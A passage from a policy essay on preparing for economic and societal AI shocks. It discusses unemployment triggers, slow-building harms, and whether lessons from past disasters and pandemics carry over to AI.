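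Suppose AI steadily raised a country's unemployment rate by 0.3 percentage points a year. After ten years, three more workers in every hundred would be unemployed, as many as in some recessions. An ordinary recession trigger would miss this increase. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed sending payments to households automatically when the unemployment rate, averaged over three months, rises at least half a point above its lowest level of the previous year. A rise of 0.3 points a year would never reach that threshold.

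A trigger with a fixed starting point would work better. If payments or training began when unemployment stood one percentage point above its 2025 level, they would start after a little over three years. But an ageing population or a trade war could also move the figure, and officials could not easily tell which was responsible. This may not matter if the aim is to help people who have lost their jobs.

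Slow change can also speed up suddenly. The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that most of the decline in routine jobs in the United States since the 1980s happened around recessions. Employers might put off replacing staff with AI until a downturn forced them to cut costs, and then do it all at once. The usual tools for fighting recessions would then help, but the lost jobs would probably not come back when the economy recovered.

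Planning methods built for emergencies tend to leave out slow harms. Mengesha and colleagues preferred scenarios with clear trigger events or tangible harms, because their start is easier to identify. One of their scenarios about concentrated power required no capability that a government could not replace. They suggest that their list had a gap or that the problem did not call for an emergency response. Mengesha also gives the example of psychological harm that builds up in vulnerable people during long-term use of AI systems. For harms like these, a review on a fixed date is more useful than a trigger, because it does not depend on anyone noticing when the harm began.

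### The case for analogy

These differences have led some critics to distrust borrowed models altogether. *The Digital Gorilla (2026)* argues that AI is too distinctive for existing approaches to regulation, although it accepts that policymakers often reason successfully by analogy. It proposes treating AI as an actor in society, alongside states, companies and individuals. This proposal is also an analogy and would need the same checks as the others.

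Hatz offers a better defence, arguing that a comparison can be useful even if the two cases differ greatly. It can supply concepts, make ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and show what will not work. For example, herd immunity fails against an attacker, but a planner who had never thought about epidemics might not have asked whether protecting most hospitals also protects the rest.

The strongest support comes from research on disasters in general. *Different Types Of Disasters And Planning Implications (1991)*, from the Disaster Research Center in the United States, questions the habit of planning separately for hurricanes, explosions and radiation, and argues for thinking about disasters in general terms. The centre had by then carried out more than 500 field studies, and its researchers found that organisations trying to help often create as many problems as the disaster itself. Much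 of the evidence from 2003 to 2026 fits this. Nobody assigned the tasks that came out of Exercise Alice, and hospitals hit by WannaCry did not know whom to phone. Because neither failure had much to do with the biology of a coronavirus or the code of a worm, many failures like these are likely to recur in an AI shock.

That research mostly concerned sudden disasters in particular communities, where the victims helped one another and nobody was working against the responders. It therefore supports borrowing lessons about organisations more than lessons about the hazards themselves. A rule that one named person must answer the emergency phone can move from hospitals to AI unchanged, but advice to lend freely or to protect two-thirds of the population depends on how money or a virus behaves.
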